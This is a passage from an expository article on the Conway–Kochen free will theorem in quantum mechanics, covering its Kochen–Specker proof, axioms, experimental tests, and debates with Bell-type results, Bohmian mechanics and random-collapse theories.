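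|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | 6 |
| (0, 1, √2) | (√2, −1, 0) | 12 |
| (1, 1, √2) | (1, −√2, 1) | 12 |

Each pattern stands for all the directions obtained by reordering its coordinates and changing their signs, counting opposite directions once. Geometrically, the 33 directions are the axes of symmetry of the three cubes obtained by rotating a cube 45 degrees about each of its three main axes separately.

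The set contains 16 complete perpendicular triples and 24 perpendicular pairs whose third partner is not in the set. Adding the missing partner to each pair gives 24 more triples, for a total of 40. The added directions matter only because SPIN then implies that the two members of each original pair cannot both be 0.

Two directions are perpendicular if the products of their matching coordinates add up to zero. For example, (√2, 1, −1) and (1, −√2, 0) are perpendicular because √2 − √2 + 0 = 0. The proof starts from the assumption that a 101 function exists and works out its values one by one. Steps 2 to 7 each have a mirror image, in which every y coordinate changes sign.

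| Step | Perpendicular directions | Value that follows | Value in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | Suppose (1, 0, 0) is 0; the others are 1 | |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) is 1 | (0, −1, 1) is 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1), (√2, 1, −1), (−√2, 1, −1) | Suppose (√2, 1, −1) is 0 | Suppose (√2, −1, −1) is 0 |
| 4 | (√2, 1, −1), (1, −√2, 0) | (1, −√2, 0) is 1 | (1, √2, 0) is 1 |
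| 5 | (0, 0, 1), (1, −√2, 0), (√2, 1, 0) | (√2, 1, 0) is 0 | (√2, −1, 0) is 0 |
| 6 | (√2, 1, 0), (1, −√2, 1) | (1, −√2, 1) is 1 | (1, √2, 1) is 1 |
| 7 | (√2, 1, 0), (1, −√2, −1) | (1, −√2, −1) is 1 | (1, √2, −1) is 1 |
| 8 | (1, −√2, 1), (1, √2, 1), (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) is 0 | |
| 9 | (1, −√2, −1), (1, √2, −1), (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) is 0 | |

The last two directions, (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1), are perpendicular, and both have the value 0. That contradicts the definition of a 101 function, so no such function exists.

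The proof chooses which direction is 0 in three places, and symmetry justifies each choice. In step 1, one of the three axes must be 0, and the set of directions looks the same from all three. In step 3, one of the last two directions must be 0, and reversing the sign of the x coordinate exchanges them. In the mirror image of step 3, exchanging the y and z coordinates and reversing both signs swaps the two candidates, (√2, −1, −1) and (−√2, −1, −1), without changing any value already settled. Any other choice would therefore lead to an equivalent contradiction.

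It follows that measurements of a spin-1 particle cannot just reveal squared spins that it already had in every direction. But a determinist can still argue that the outcome for a direction depends on which two other directions the experimenter measures with it. The z direction might give 1 when she measures it with x and y, and 0 when she measures it with a different perpendicular pair. Theories that allow this are called contextual, and the Kochen–Specker result does not rule them out. The free will theorem uses the distant twin particle to exclude this possibility.

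### The main proof

Suppose, contrary to the theorem, that both particles' responses are functions of earlier events. Let θₐ be the function that gives the three outcomes of Alice's experiment, and θ_b the function that gives Bob's single outcome. A contradiction follows in six steps.

1. To be safe, let each function depend on all the settings and on everything else that might matter. Alice's outcomes are θₐ(x, y, z, w; α) and Bob's outcome is θ_b(x, y, z, w; β). Here α and β stand for all the relevant facts that do not depend on the settings.
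2. By MIN, Alice's outcomes do not depend on w, and Bob's outcome does not depend on x, y and z. The functions are therefore θₐ(x, y, z; α) and θ_b(w; β).
3. Hold α and β fixed at values they can have when the experimenters choose. By MIN, Alice can still choose any of the 40 triples and Bob any of the 33 directions. The functions must therefore give an outcome for every one of these choices, including those that nobody makes. With α and β fixed, one can write them simply as θₐ(x, y, z) and θ_b(w).
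4. By TWIN, Bob's outcome matches Alice's whenever he chooses one of her directions. So θₐ(x, y, z) = (θ_b(x), θ_b(y), θ_b(z)).
5. By SPIN, θₐ(x, y, z) always consists of two 1s and one 0. So θ_b assigns two 1s and one 0 to every perpendicular triple.
6. That makes θ_b a 101 function on the 33 directions, and no such function exists.

For the 24 triples that include an added direction, TWIN equates Alice's and Bob's outcomes only in the two directions that Bob can choose. This is enough, since SPIN still prevents the outcomes in those two directions from both being 0.

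Step 4 rules out the possibility that Alice's outcome for a direction depends on which triple she measures. Suppose that z belongs to two of her triples and that Bob measures only z. His outcome can't vary with her choice of triple, and hers must match his, so hers can't vary with it either.

The division of facts in step 1 needs care because many facts depend on the settings. The temperature of a coil, for example, may depend on how Alice has turned the magnet. Conway and Kochen replace any such fact with a list of the values it would have for each of the 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations of settings. The list is the same whichever combination the experimenters choose, so it can be part of α or β.

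Alice's outcome might also depend on an event that happens after her choice and is not a function of anything earlier. Such an event in the apparatus would block step 1. But then earlier events would have failed to determine something that happened near the particle, which is what the theorem claims. Conway and Kochen therefore say that, strictly, the universe's response near the particle is free, and that calling the particle itself free is a convenient shorthand.

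The contradiction shows only that the two responses are not both functions of the past. But it is hard to keep even one of them determined. If the past determined Bob's outcome for each direction, TWIN would require Alice's outcomes to match those values in every direction he might choose, and the Kochen–Specker result would apply again.

The 2008 version is also stronger in another way. The 2006 version showed that the particle's response is not a function of events from which light could have reached it. The 2008 version extends this to all events that any chosen observer would count as earlier, however far away. It also allows other kinds of information to travel faster than light or backwards in time, provided they do not reveal the distant setting.

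### Whether the axioms are consistent

Conway and Kochen show that the axioms are consistent, and that two particles can always agree even when nothing has settled the outcome in advance, by imagining an agent called Janus who produces all the outcomes. Janus picks one observer and handles the measurements in the order in which they happen for that observer. He tosses a coin for each outcome unless SPIN or TWIN already determines it. If Bob measures z first and the coin gives 0, Janus must later give Alice a 0 for z and 1s for the other two directions.

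Alice and Bob could not tell from anything they observe whose point of view Janus had picked. They could not use him to send each other messages, since neither can control the coin. Conway and Kochen use Janus only to show that the axioms can all be true together, as a mathematician might use a model to show that a strange geometry is consistent. They accept the agreement between the particles as a fact and do not try to explain it.

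### How much error the theorem allows

No experimenter can set up exactly perpendicular directions, so in practice SPIN and TWIN will sometimes appear to fail. Conway and Kochen show that the theorem still holds. Let εₛ be the largest proportion of cases in which SPIN fails for directions that seem perpendicular to the experimenter, and let εₜ be the largest proportion in which TWIN fails for directions that seem parallel.

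The main proof uses TWIN once for each of Alice's three directions, and then SPIN once. So θ_b would behave like a 101 function in all but a proportion 3εₜ + εₛ of cases. But any assignment of 0s and 1s goes wrong on at least one of the 40 triples. If Alice picks among the triples evenly and at random, determinism of the kind that the theorem targets therefore requires that

3εₜ + εₛ ≥ 1/40.

Quantum mechanics predicts a much smaller number. If the angle between two directions is φ, the squared spins differ with probability (2/3) sin²φ. If every angle is correct to within δ, in radians, then

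εₜ ≤ 2δ²/3 and εₛ ≤ (6δ² + 4δ³ + δ⁴)/3,

which together give

3εₜ + εₛ ≤ 4δ² + (4δ³ + δ⁴)/3.

If the angles are accurate to within one degree (about 0.0175 radians), TWIN fails at most about once in 4,900 cases and SPIN at most about once in 1,600. The combined figure is less than 1 in 800, while determinism requires at least 1 in 40. If the angles are accurate to within a sixtieth of a degree, the combined figure falls to about 1 in 2.9 million. By Conway and Kochen's formula, it stays below 1 in 40 until the angles are off by about four and a half degrees.

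The theorem therefore doesn't depend on quantum mechanics being exactly true. If physicists replace it with a better theory, the argument still works as long as SPIN and TWIN are nearly always true under the new theory. The theorem doesn't depend on special relativity being exactly true either. General relativity is more accurate, but the curvature of space near the solar system is far too slight to affect the angles noticeably.

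### How far experiments have tested the axioms

In 2006, Conway and Kochen's experiment was only a thought experiment. They noted that a human decision takes at least a tenth of a second, during which light travels almost 20,000 miles, so no two places on Earth are far enough apart for Alice and Bob to make their choices in person. Computers can choose fast enough, but using them requires the assumption that the particles' responses do not depend on the details of the program. Someone also has to choose the program, so the argument still assumes that experimenters are free.

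According to Cator and Landsman, nobody had performed the experiment on entangled spin-1 particles by 2014. Several groups have since carried out related experiments with photons. In *Nonlocality from Local Contextuality*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2016) tested an inequality that follows from Conway and Kochen's assumptions. The inequality relies on a simpler puzzle than the one with 33 directions.

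Each photon in their experiment had two properties, path and polarization, with two possible values each. These allow nine measurements, each with the outcome +1 or −1, that can be arranged in a three-by-three grid. Quantum mechanics predicts that the three outcomes in each row and in two of the columns multiply to +1, while those in the remaining column multiply to −1. No fixed set of nine outcomes can satisfy all six predictions, because multiplying the six products together uses every outcome twice and so gives +1, whereas the predicted products multiply to −1.

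Alice measured the three properties in a row or column on one photon, and Bob measured one of the same properties on its twin. The grid replaces SPIN, and the agreement between the photons replaces TWIN. Liu and colleagues added the six products, with the sign of the exceptional one reversed, to twelve measures of agreement, for a perfect score of 18. If earlier events fix the outcomes and the distant setting makes no difference, the score can't exceed 16, because one wrong product lowers it by 2. They measured a score of 17.247, with an uncertainty of 0.019.

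Liu and colleagues say that their experiment can count as a test of the free will theorem, apart from some loopholes, but these loopholes are substantial. The team detected only 3.3% of the photons and had to assume that these were a fair sample. They also assumed that the two metres between the laboratories kept information about each setting from reaching the other side. The statistics on one side showed no sign of the setting on the other, but this can't exclude a hidden influence. Alice also made three measurements in succession on one photon, and *Connecting Quantum Contextuality and Nonlocality* (2026) notes that experiments of this type rely on the assumption that such measurements do not disturb one another.

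Other experiments make only one measurement on each photon, which avoids successive measurements. They also use qutrits, systems with three distinguishable states, which have the same mathematical description as the spin of a spin-1 particle. In October 2016, the University of Science and Technology of China announced such an experiment by a team under Li Chuanfeng, one of Liu's co-authors (USTC 2016). The team followed a plan from *Proposal of a two-qutrit contextuality test* (2010), by Adán Cabello and Marcelo Terra Cunha, and found that fixed outcomes that do not depend on the other measurements could not explain the results. *Three-dimensional entanglement on a silicon chip* (2019) reports a similar test on a chip, whose result exceeded the limit for such outcomes by 9.5 standard deviations.

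In *Orbital Angular Momentum Experiment Converting Contextuality into Nonlocality*, Sheng, Zhang and Chen (2024) used pairs of photons whose wavefronts twist like a corkscrew. The amount of twist can take many values, so they could run tests with three, four and six states per photon. Each test compares a weighted sum of probabilities with the highest value it could have if earlier events fixed the outcomes and distant settings made no difference to them.

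| States per photon | Directions | Limit for fixed outcomes | Quantum prediction | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 11 | 11.67 | 11.573 ± 0.012 |
| 4 | 18 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.399 ± 0.027 |
| 6 | 21 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.259 ± 0.038 |

The three-state test is the closest to the theorem. It uses 13 directions, too few to rule out every assignment of 0s and 1s as Peres's 33 do, so it has to rely on averages. The measured value was 48 standard deviations above the limit. Sheng and colleagues present their method as a step towards a test without loopholes, but the filtering that improved the entanglement also reduced the number of photons they could detect.

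None of these experiments measured the squared spin of entangled spin-1 particles along Peres's directions. They support the quantum predictions in closely related cases, but the main reason to believe SPIN and TWIN is still that both follow from quantum mechanics, which has passed a very large number of other tests. The relativistic axiom, FIN, is harder to test. Conway and Kochen acknowledged in 2006 that no experiment could verify it directly, even in principle, and they based it on relativity and the principle that effects never come before their causes.

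### The finite-precision objection

In 1999, the physicist David Meyer raised a subtler problem about inexact angles. The Kochen–Specker proof needs directions such as (0, 1, √2), but no experimenter can tell whether she has measured exactly that direction or one extremely close to it. Perhaps the particle has outcomes only for some directions, and these happen to allow a 101 function. If such directions lie arbitrarily close to every other direction, nobody would notice that the rest were missing.

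One such set consists of the directions whose coordinates are all fractions when the arrow has length 1, such as (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Multiplying out the denominators and dividing out any common factors gives three whole numbers, in this case (1, 2, 2). Exactly one of the three is always odd. We can then assign 0 to a direction if its last whole number is odd, and 1 otherwise.

This rule gives a 101 function. If two directions had their odd number in the same position, the products of their matching coordinates would add up to an odd number, which can't be zero, so the directions would not be perpendicular. The odd number therefore falls once in each position in any perpendicular triple, and exactly one direction gets a 0. For example, (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, −2) and (2, −2, 1) are perpendicular and get 1, 1 and 0. The rule doesn't cover Peres's set only because some of the directions in it have √2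 in their coordinates. Adrian Kent and Rob Clifton later extended Meyer's result by constructing sets in which no direction belongs to more than one perpendicular triple. Assigning suitable values is then trivial, and Kent and Clifton could also reproduce the statistics of every quantum state.

The free will theorem uses the Kochen–Specker result, so Cator and Landsman warned that the same objection might affect it. Hermens (2014), in *Conway-Kochen and the Finite Precision Loophole*, argues that it does not, though he accepts that the objection succeeds against the proof as literally stated. If Alice and Bob can measure only the directions in one of these special sets, functions like θₐ and θ_b exist. They are even easier to get if none of the directions available to Alice is ever exactly the same as one of Bob's, because TWIN then never applies and the functions cannot violate it.

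But TWIN is supposed to be testable by experiment. If nobody can tell whether two directions are exactly the same, a test can only compare directions that are very nearly the same. Hermens therefore restates the axiom so that Alice's and Bob's outcomes agree in most cases when their directions are close enough. Quantum mechanics predicts this, and any experiment that confirmed TWIN would in practice confirm the restated version.

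The special sets can't satisfy the restated axiom. The mathematician Marcus Appleby proved that every 101 function on such a set has a region where each direction has others arbitrarily close to it with the opposite value. The odd-number rule behaves this way over the whole sphere. If it gave the true outcomes, two detectors a thousandth of a degree apart could easily disagree, although quantum mechanics predicts disagreement in fewer than one case in a billion at that angle.

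For a single particle, the objection still has force because there is no twin to compare it with. A determinist can say that the z direction in one of Alice's triples is never quite the same as the z direction in another, so their outcomes may differ. With two particles, the determinist also has to explain why Bob's outcome for a direction close to both of these agrees with Alice's in nearly every run. Conway and Kochen's error estimate relies on this same kind of agreement, since it assumes only that measurements that seem parallel nearly always match.

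## Whether the theorem refutes determinism and random-collapse theories

Conway and Kochen concluded from the free will theorem that the world is indeterministic, so that "no future theory can return us to a clockwork universe". They also concluded that no relativistic theory can explain how a quantum state collapses to one outcome. They apply this even to theories like GRW, in which collapses happen at random. That is surprising, because one might expect the theorem to support indeterministic theories.

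Critics mostly dispute what the theorem implies rather than its proof, and most of the argument concerns MIN, the axiom that neither outcome depends on the distant experimenter's choice.

### Bell's theorem

John Bell published a similar result about determinism in 1964. Cator and Landsman present it with pairs of entangled photons. Alice and Bob each receive one photon from a pair and choose the angle of a polariser, a filter that the photon either passes or doesn't. If the angles differ by φ, quantum mechanics predicts a probability of sin²φ that one photon passes and the other doesn't. At equal angles, either both pass or neither does.

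In Cator and Landsman's version, Alice sets her polariser at 0° or 3θ, and Bob sets his at θ or 3θ. If θ is 70°, then 3θ is 210°, which is the same setting as 30° because half a turn makes no difference to a polariser. So Alice chooses between 0° and 30°, and Bob between 30° and 70°.

Now suppose that earlier events determine the outcomes, and that parameter independence holds, so that neither outcome depends on the distant setting. Each pair of photons then has four fixed outcomes: A₀ and A₃₀ for Alice's two settings, and B₃₀ and B₇₀ for Bob's. If A₀ differs from B₇₀, then two neighbours must differ somewhere along the chain A₀, B₃₀, A₃₀, B₇₀. It follows that

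P(A₀ ≠ B₇₀) ≤ P(A₀ ≠ B₃₀) + P(A₃₀ ≠ B₃₀) + P(A₃₀ ≠ B₇₀).

According to quantum mechanics, the right-hand side is sin²30° + sin²0° + sin²40° = 0.250 + 0 + 0.413 = 0.663, but the left-hand side is sin²70° = 0.883. These assumptions therefore contradict the quantum predictions, and experiments by Alain Aspect in Paris and Nicolas Gisin in Geneva have confirmed predictions of this kind.

Alice and Bob can test only one combination of settings on each pair, so they have to compare results from different pairs. The comparison requires measurement independence, the condition that the settings are not correlated with the particles' hidden variables. Superdeterminists deny this condition. Without it, the pairs they tested at 0° and 70° might have been unusual.

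### What the free will theorem adds to Bell's

Both theorems assume determinism and parameter independence. Cator and Landsman find that they differ in their other assumptions.

| | Bell's theorem of 1964 | Free will theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Statistically independent of the hidden variables | Every combination of settings and hidden variables is possible |
| Quantum predictions | How often two photons differ at various angles | Squared spins always agree along the same direction, and exactly one in each perpendicular triple is 0 |
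| Probability theory | Needed | Not needed |

The free will theorem therefore assumes less, but experiments support its quantum predictions less directly.

Conway and Kochen's wording is open to the objection that they assume what they set out to prove, since a determinist thinks that no choice is free in their sense. Wüthrich sums up the theorem as "indeterminism in, indeterminism out". Cator and Landsman's version avoids this objection. They let the complete state of the world determine both the settings and the outcomes, and require only that the particles' hidden variables leave every setting possible. A deterministic world can meet that requirement. If Alice picks her settings from the digits of an old telephone directory, the past fixes her choices, but the particles' hidden variables may be unrelated to the directory. Wüthrich's complaint is fair against the axiom as Conway and Kochen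 state it, but the proof doesn't need the experimenters' choices to be undetermined.

The core of the argument predates 2006. According to Conway and Kochen, Kochen used twinned spin-1 particles in the 1970s to show that Bell's locality condition rules out contextual hidden variables. The Kochen–Specker result rules out non-contextual ones. Peter Heywood and Michael Redhead published a similar argument in 1983, as did Allen Stairs, and Harvey Brown and George Svetlichny extended it in 1990. Bassi and Ghirardi, in *The Conway-Kochen Argument and relativistic GRW Models*, point out that these earlier papers presented the result as a proof of non-locality, meaning that events can depend on what happens far away, and made no claims about the freedom of particles.

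Avoiding probabilities was not new either, as Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger had done so in 1989 with three entangled particles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in 2006 that the result was "folklore" among people who think about entanglement. In *The relativity of originality*, he recalls that he had used almost the same argument four years earlier against Stephen Wolfram's proposal that the universe is a simple deterministic computer program. But he credits Conway and Kochen with stating the assumptions more clearly and finding a memorable name.

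In a 2009 reply about what was new in their theorem, Conway and Kochen mentioned removing the restriction to non-contextual theories. They also argued that their proof, because it does not use probabilities, applies to theories that earlier theorems had not addressed, such as relativistic versions of GRW. The earlier papers had already removed the restriction, so the theorem's claim to novelty depends largely on whether it applies to random-collapse theories.

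### How Bohm's theory escapes

Bohm's deterministic theory survives both theorems because it violates parameter independence. Its guidance equation gives the velocity of particle k as

dQₖ/dt = (ħ/mₖ) Im(∇ₖψ/ψ), evaluated at Q₁, Q₂, ..., Q_N.

Here Q₁ to Q_N are the positions of all N particles, mₖ is the mass of particle k, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and ψ is the wave function, which represents the quantum state. Im stands for the imaginary part, and ∇ₖψ measures how ψ varies with the position of particle k. When particles are entangled, the velocity of each depends on where the others are at that moment, however distant they are. If Alice turns her magnet, her particle takes a different path, and this can change the path of Bob's particle and so his outcome. Bob can't detect the change because he doesn't know the exact starting positions, and the change disappears when he averages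 over them.

This escape relies on the phrase "at that very moment", which requires a single correct time order for distant events. No experiment could reveal that order, and for observers who order the events differently, some choices affect outcomes that have already happened.

Tumulka (2006), in *Comment on “The Free Will Theorem”*, argues that if experimenters can choose any settings, then in every deterministic theory that fits the quantum predictions, some observers would find an outcome depending on a setting chosen later. In a deterministic theory, an outcome is a function of earlier facts and of the settings. If no observer would find it depending on a later setting, it could depend only on settings from which light could have reached it. The theory would then be local, and Bell showed that no local theory can fit the quantum predictions.

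Conway and Kochen's narrower claim, that no relativistic version of Bohm's theory can exist, is therefore correct if a relativistic theory must treat all observers alike and never let a choice affect the past. Bohm's theory doesn't meet that requirement, but it makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics in the experiments the theorem concerns. So a determinist can keep the theory by accepting that relativity describes what people can observe, but not everything that happens. Having to accept this may be a good reason to dislike determinism, but it doesn't prove determinism false.

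### Randomness given in advance

Conway and Kochen argue briefly against random-collapse theories under the heading "Randomness can't help". Suppose a theory uses random numbers to settle the particles' responses. Even if each number is generated only when it is used, it should make no difference if the whole sequence existed beforehand. The responses would then be functions of earlier facts, including the random numbers, and the theorem rules out such functions. In *Free Will in a Quantum World?*, Allori repeats the philosopher Tarun Menon's comparison to a dice game between two friends, which would be the same if they rolled all the dice in advance and wrote down the results.

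The argument fails because quantum outcomes depend on the settings in a way that dice rolls don't. To see how, it helps to separate two conditions that a deterministic theory runs together. Bell later replaced determinism with a condition that also applies to random theories. Write a and b for the two settings, A and B for the outcomes, and λ for the full state of the particles. Bell's locality condition is

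P(A and B | a, b, λ) = P(A | a, λ) × P(B | b, λ).

Jon Jarrett showed in 1984 that Bell's condition is equivalent to parameter independence and outcome independence together. Outcome independence means that, given the full state and both settings, knowing one outcome doesn't change the probability of the other. The quantum predictions conflict with Bell's condition, so at least one of the two must fail. In a deterministic theory every probability is already 0 or 1, so knowing a further outcome can't change it. Outcome independence therefore always holds, and parameter independence has to fail. In a random theory, parameter independence can hold while outcome independence fails.

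Bassi and Ghirardi work this out for the twinned spin-1 particles. If Alice does nothing, Bob gets 0 with probability 1/3. If she first measures along his direction, he is certain to get the same result as her, whether 0 or 1, so outcome independence fails. But she gets 0 a third of the time, so his overall probability of getting 0 is (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 0) = 1/3. This is the same as if she had done nothing, so parameter independence holds.

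Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, refute the claim about randomness with a very simple random model. Alice measures three perpendicular directions x, y and z, and Bob measures w. The model has no hidden variables, only probabilities for each pair of results:

| Alice's outcomes for x, y, z | Bob's outcome | w = x | w = y | w = z | w is none of these |
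|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/9 |

SPIN holds because Alice always gets exactly one 0. TWIN holds because Bob's outcome always matches hers when he picks one of her directions. In every column, each of Alice's three results has a total probability of 1/3, and Bob gets 0 with probability 1/3. So neither side's probabilities depend on the distant setting, which means parameter independence holds too.

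The last column differs from the quantum predictions, which depend on the angles between w and Alice's directions. But Goldstein and colleagues note that the quantum probabilities also form a model that satisfies all three conditions. Conway and Kochen had come close to such a model. Janus, the imaginary agent in their consistency proof, tosses a coin whenever SPIN and TWIN leave an outcome open. With suitably weighted coins, he would produce the probabilities in the table.

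Since random models can satisfy SPIN, TWIN and parameter independence, and deterministic ones can't, any method of turning a random model into a deterministic one must break one of these conditions. Conway and Kochen's method breaks parameter independence. In their 2008 version, they imagine a separate list of random results, drawn up in advance, for each of the 1,320 combinations of settings. Once Alice and Bob have chosen their settings, the particles respond according to the list for that combination.

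Suppose Alice measures x, y and z. The list for w = x might give her 0, 1, 1 and Bob 0, while the list for w = y gives her 1, 0, 1 and Bob 0. Each entry respects SPIN and TWIN. But Alice gets 0 for x if Bob chooses x, and 1 for x if he chooses y, so her outcome depends on his setting. The free will theorem proves that nobody can coordinate the lists so that this never happens, because coordinated lists would supply exactly the functions that it rules out. Dice rolls can be written down in advance without this problem because no roll depends on a choice that somebody else makes far away.

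Wüthrich adds an objection he credits to Guido Bacciagaluppi. If replacing random events with lists drawn up beforehand is always legitimate, then the free responses of Conway and Kochen's particles can be replaced in the same way. Those responses would then be functions of the past, which contradicts the theorem. If the replacement is not legitimate, it can't be used against GRW either. Wüthrich prefers the second conclusion, because a theory whose results are all on a list is no longer truly random.

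### Whether MIN concerns outcomes or probabilities

Conway and Kochen could reply that parameter independence is weaker than the axiom they had in mind. Goldstein and colleagues report that Kochen suggested this to Tumulka. In Kochen's view, Alice's *actual outcome* must be independent of Bob's choice, not only its probability. This reply has some force, because for some observers her result has already appeared when he chooses. According to Wüthrich, Menon similarly reads MIN as the claim that Alice's outcome would have been the same if Bob had chosen differently.

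Goldstein and colleagues reply that they can't see why a random theory should have to meet this requirement, or what exactly the requirement would mean. *On the Free Will Theorem of Conway and Kochen* makes the same point, arguing that either MIN is unreasonable or Conway and Kochen's claim about random theories is false, depending on how one interprets the axiom for such theories.

Even the stronger reading doesn't seem to produce a contradiction by itself. Suppose Alice gets 0, 1, 1, and would have got this whatever Bob had chosen. The proof also needs an outcome for Bob in each of his 33 directions, including the ones he didn't choose. Alice's result and TWIN settle at most three of these. If the world is random, there may be no fact about what he would have got in the others, just as there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. The stronger MIN is a much greater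 threat to random theories if there is always such a fact, but that is a further assumption, which Conway and Kochen don't argue for.

Wüthrich thinks the ambiguity also weakens the case against determinism. If MIN is about probabilities, Bell had already shown that deterministic theories violate it. If it is about what would have happened, or about causes, it goes beyond what relativity supports, and a follower of Bohm can reject it. He is right about the first reading, but his point about the second matters less than he suggests. In a deterministic theory, if an outcome's probability doesn't vary with the distant setting, neither does the outcome, so the two readings nearly coincide, and the difference between them matters mainly for random theories.

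### The dispute over relativistic collapse

Tumulka was defending his own theory, a relativistic version of GRW called rGRWf. In it, matter consists of "flashes", events at single points in space and time. With a reasonable choice of constants, about 100 million flashes occur every second in a cubic centimetre of water. Each flash is the centre of a random collapse. The basic law gives the joint probabilities of all the flashes, and it takes the same form for every observer moving at constant velocity.

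To apply the theory to entangled particles, Tumulka leaves out the detectors and simply waits for about 100 million years until each particle has flashed. He describes the process from the point of view of one observer:

1. Alice's particle happens to flash first. The flash appears on one of the paths leading out of her magnet, with the probability that the Born rule gives.
2. The joint state of both particles collapses to fit that result.
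3. Bob's particle later flashes on one of his paths, with the probability that the Born rule gives for the collapsed state.

For another observer, Bob's flash comes first and affects the probabilities of Alice's. The joint probabilities are the same in both descriptions. Tumulka concludes that there is no fact about which flash influenced the other, and that a theory doesn't need one.

In *Reply to Comments of Bassi, Ghirardi, and Tumulka on the Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen answer that even if the flashes depend on the observer's point of view, the spots on the screens do not. If Alice's outcome is a function that depends on Bob's choice, MIN is false. If each outcome is a function that does not depend on the other experimenter's choice, the contradiction follows.

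This reply assumes that such functions exist. Tumulka had introduced them only to show what would happen if someone made his theory deterministic by fixing the random events beforehand. In the original theory, the earlier facts and the settings determine only probabilities. The reply is therefore a good argument against a deterministic version of rGRWf, but it doesn't refute the original random theory.

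Tumulka accepts that a random theory can be equivalent to a deterministic one in a certain sense. If a theory covers the whole universe, including the experimenters, all its random events can be treated as if they were settled at the beginning. But the particles' responses would then be arranged to suit choices that the experimenters had not yet made. Tumulka thinks a good theory should specify how the particles would respond to any setting, whether or not the experimenters are free.

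Bassi and Ghirardi were easier for Conway and Kochen to criticize, because they wrote that Alice's outcome must depend on Bob's outcome, and "in particular on the choice of directions made by B". Conway and Kochen called this admission "quite astonishing", because for some observers Bob makes his choice five minutes after Alice's result appears. Bassi and Ghirardi's wording is unfortunate, since their calculation shows that Bob's choice makes no difference to Alice's probabilities. The collapsed state depends on which direction Bob measured, but Alice can't learn his direction from her result.

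The two sides also disagree about what makes a theory relativistic. Bassi and Ghirardi expect a relativistic collapse theory to give every observer the same probabilities, although the collapses would spread instantly. Conway and Kochen want the whole account of what happens, not only the predictions, to be the same for every observer. Suarez (2010), in *The Free Will Theorem and the Flash Ontology*, a comment on a note by Gisin, quotes the view that Tumulka and his colleagues are right that rGRWf is "as covariant as possible", meaning that it treats observers as equally as any such theory can, and that Conway and Kochen are right that it is no more covariant than that.

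In 2006 rGRWf covered only particles that don't exert forces on one another, which is enough for this experiment but not for a theory of the world. Fay Dowker and Joe Henson had a collapse theory that allowed such forces, but it replaced continuous space and time with a lattice of separate points. Bassi and Ghirardi thought nobody had found a fully satisfactory relativistic theory. That justified continuing the search, and the free will theorem gives no reason to think it must fail.

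### What survives

The theorem does restrict the kind of randomness a collapse theory can use. The two particles cannot each carry a predetermined set of measurement results, even if chance produced those results when the particles were made. Chance must determine the two outcomes jointly, and at least partly after the experimenters have chosen what to measure.

Critics of Conway and Kochen, including Bassi, Ghirardi and Tumulka, often hold that Bell's theorem already forces everyone to give up locality, whether or not the world is deterministic, so giving up determinism gains nothing. Conway and Kochen agree that Bell's locality condition is false, but insist that MIN is a different condition. The two conditions do differ if MIN means parameter independence, because the model in the table violates Bell's condition but satisfies parameter independence. Giving up determinism therefore does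 gain something, because it allows a theory in which no distant choice affects the probabilities of anyone's outcome.

Anyone who accepts the quantum predictions must give up determinism, parameter independence or the assumption that the measurement settings are unrelated to the particles. They can avoid this choice by denying that each measurement has a single outcome, as the many-worlds theory does.

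Wüthrich argues that the question of determinism therefore remains open, and he finds the same weakness in an older argument for indeterminism, which rests on a theorem Andrew Gleason proved in 1957. According to the theorem, for any system with at least three distinguishable states, probabilities that satisfy certain natural conditions must follow the Born rule. The argument is that a deterministic theory would have to give every possible outcome a probability of 0 or 1, which no quantum state does. Bell pointed out in 1966 that this argument, like the Kochen–Specker result, rules out only non-contextual theories. It does not rule out Bohm's theory, which is contextual.

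Perhaps no observation could settle the matter. Edward Nelson devised a theory in which particles always have exact positions, as in Bohm's theory, but move partly at random. The two theories make the same predictions. Wüthrich warns that Nelson's theory has serious weaknesses and that nobody knows whether it can be completed. If it can, and one of the two theories is right, no experiment will ever show which.

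Conway and Kochen themselves described a quicker way to remove the determinism from Bohm's theory. In that theory, particles have exact starting positions, and experiments gradually narrow down what they could be. One can say instead that only the range of possible positions exists, and that it narrows because the particles make free choices. The predictions don't change. Conway and Kochen used this to show that quantum mechanics is consistent with the freedom of particles, but it equally suggests that the success of quantum mechanics can't rule out determinism.

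Other theories are easier to tell apart. An experiment that detected GRW's spontaneous collapses would be strong evidence for indeterminism. Wüthrich adds that someone might still construct a deterministic theory that makes the same predictions.

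## Whether the particles' freedom in the theorem is free will

The free will theorem is about whether earlier events determine the outcomes of certain measurements. Even if they don't, saying that particles have free will is a further claim. Conway and Kochen made this claim deliberately, and preferred the word "free" to "random", "stochastic" or "indeterminate".

### Why Conway and Kochen call particles free

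Physicists usually assume that experimenters can choose their settings freely, which in the theorem means that the past does not determine the choice. Conway and Kochen's basic argument is that if people call this property free will in an experimenter, they should also call it free will in a particle.

Conway and Kochen also suspect that the particles' freedom explains human freedom. They propose that particles make decisions all the time, but that most of these are "ineffectual flutterings" that nearly cancel out on a large scale. They believe that the brain somehow prevents part of the cancellation and combines what is left into a person's free will. Lucretius had a similar idea in antiquity, that atoms swerve unpredictably and so make room for free will. Conway and Kochen admitted in 2008 that nobody yet understands how the decisions of particles are connected to those of people.

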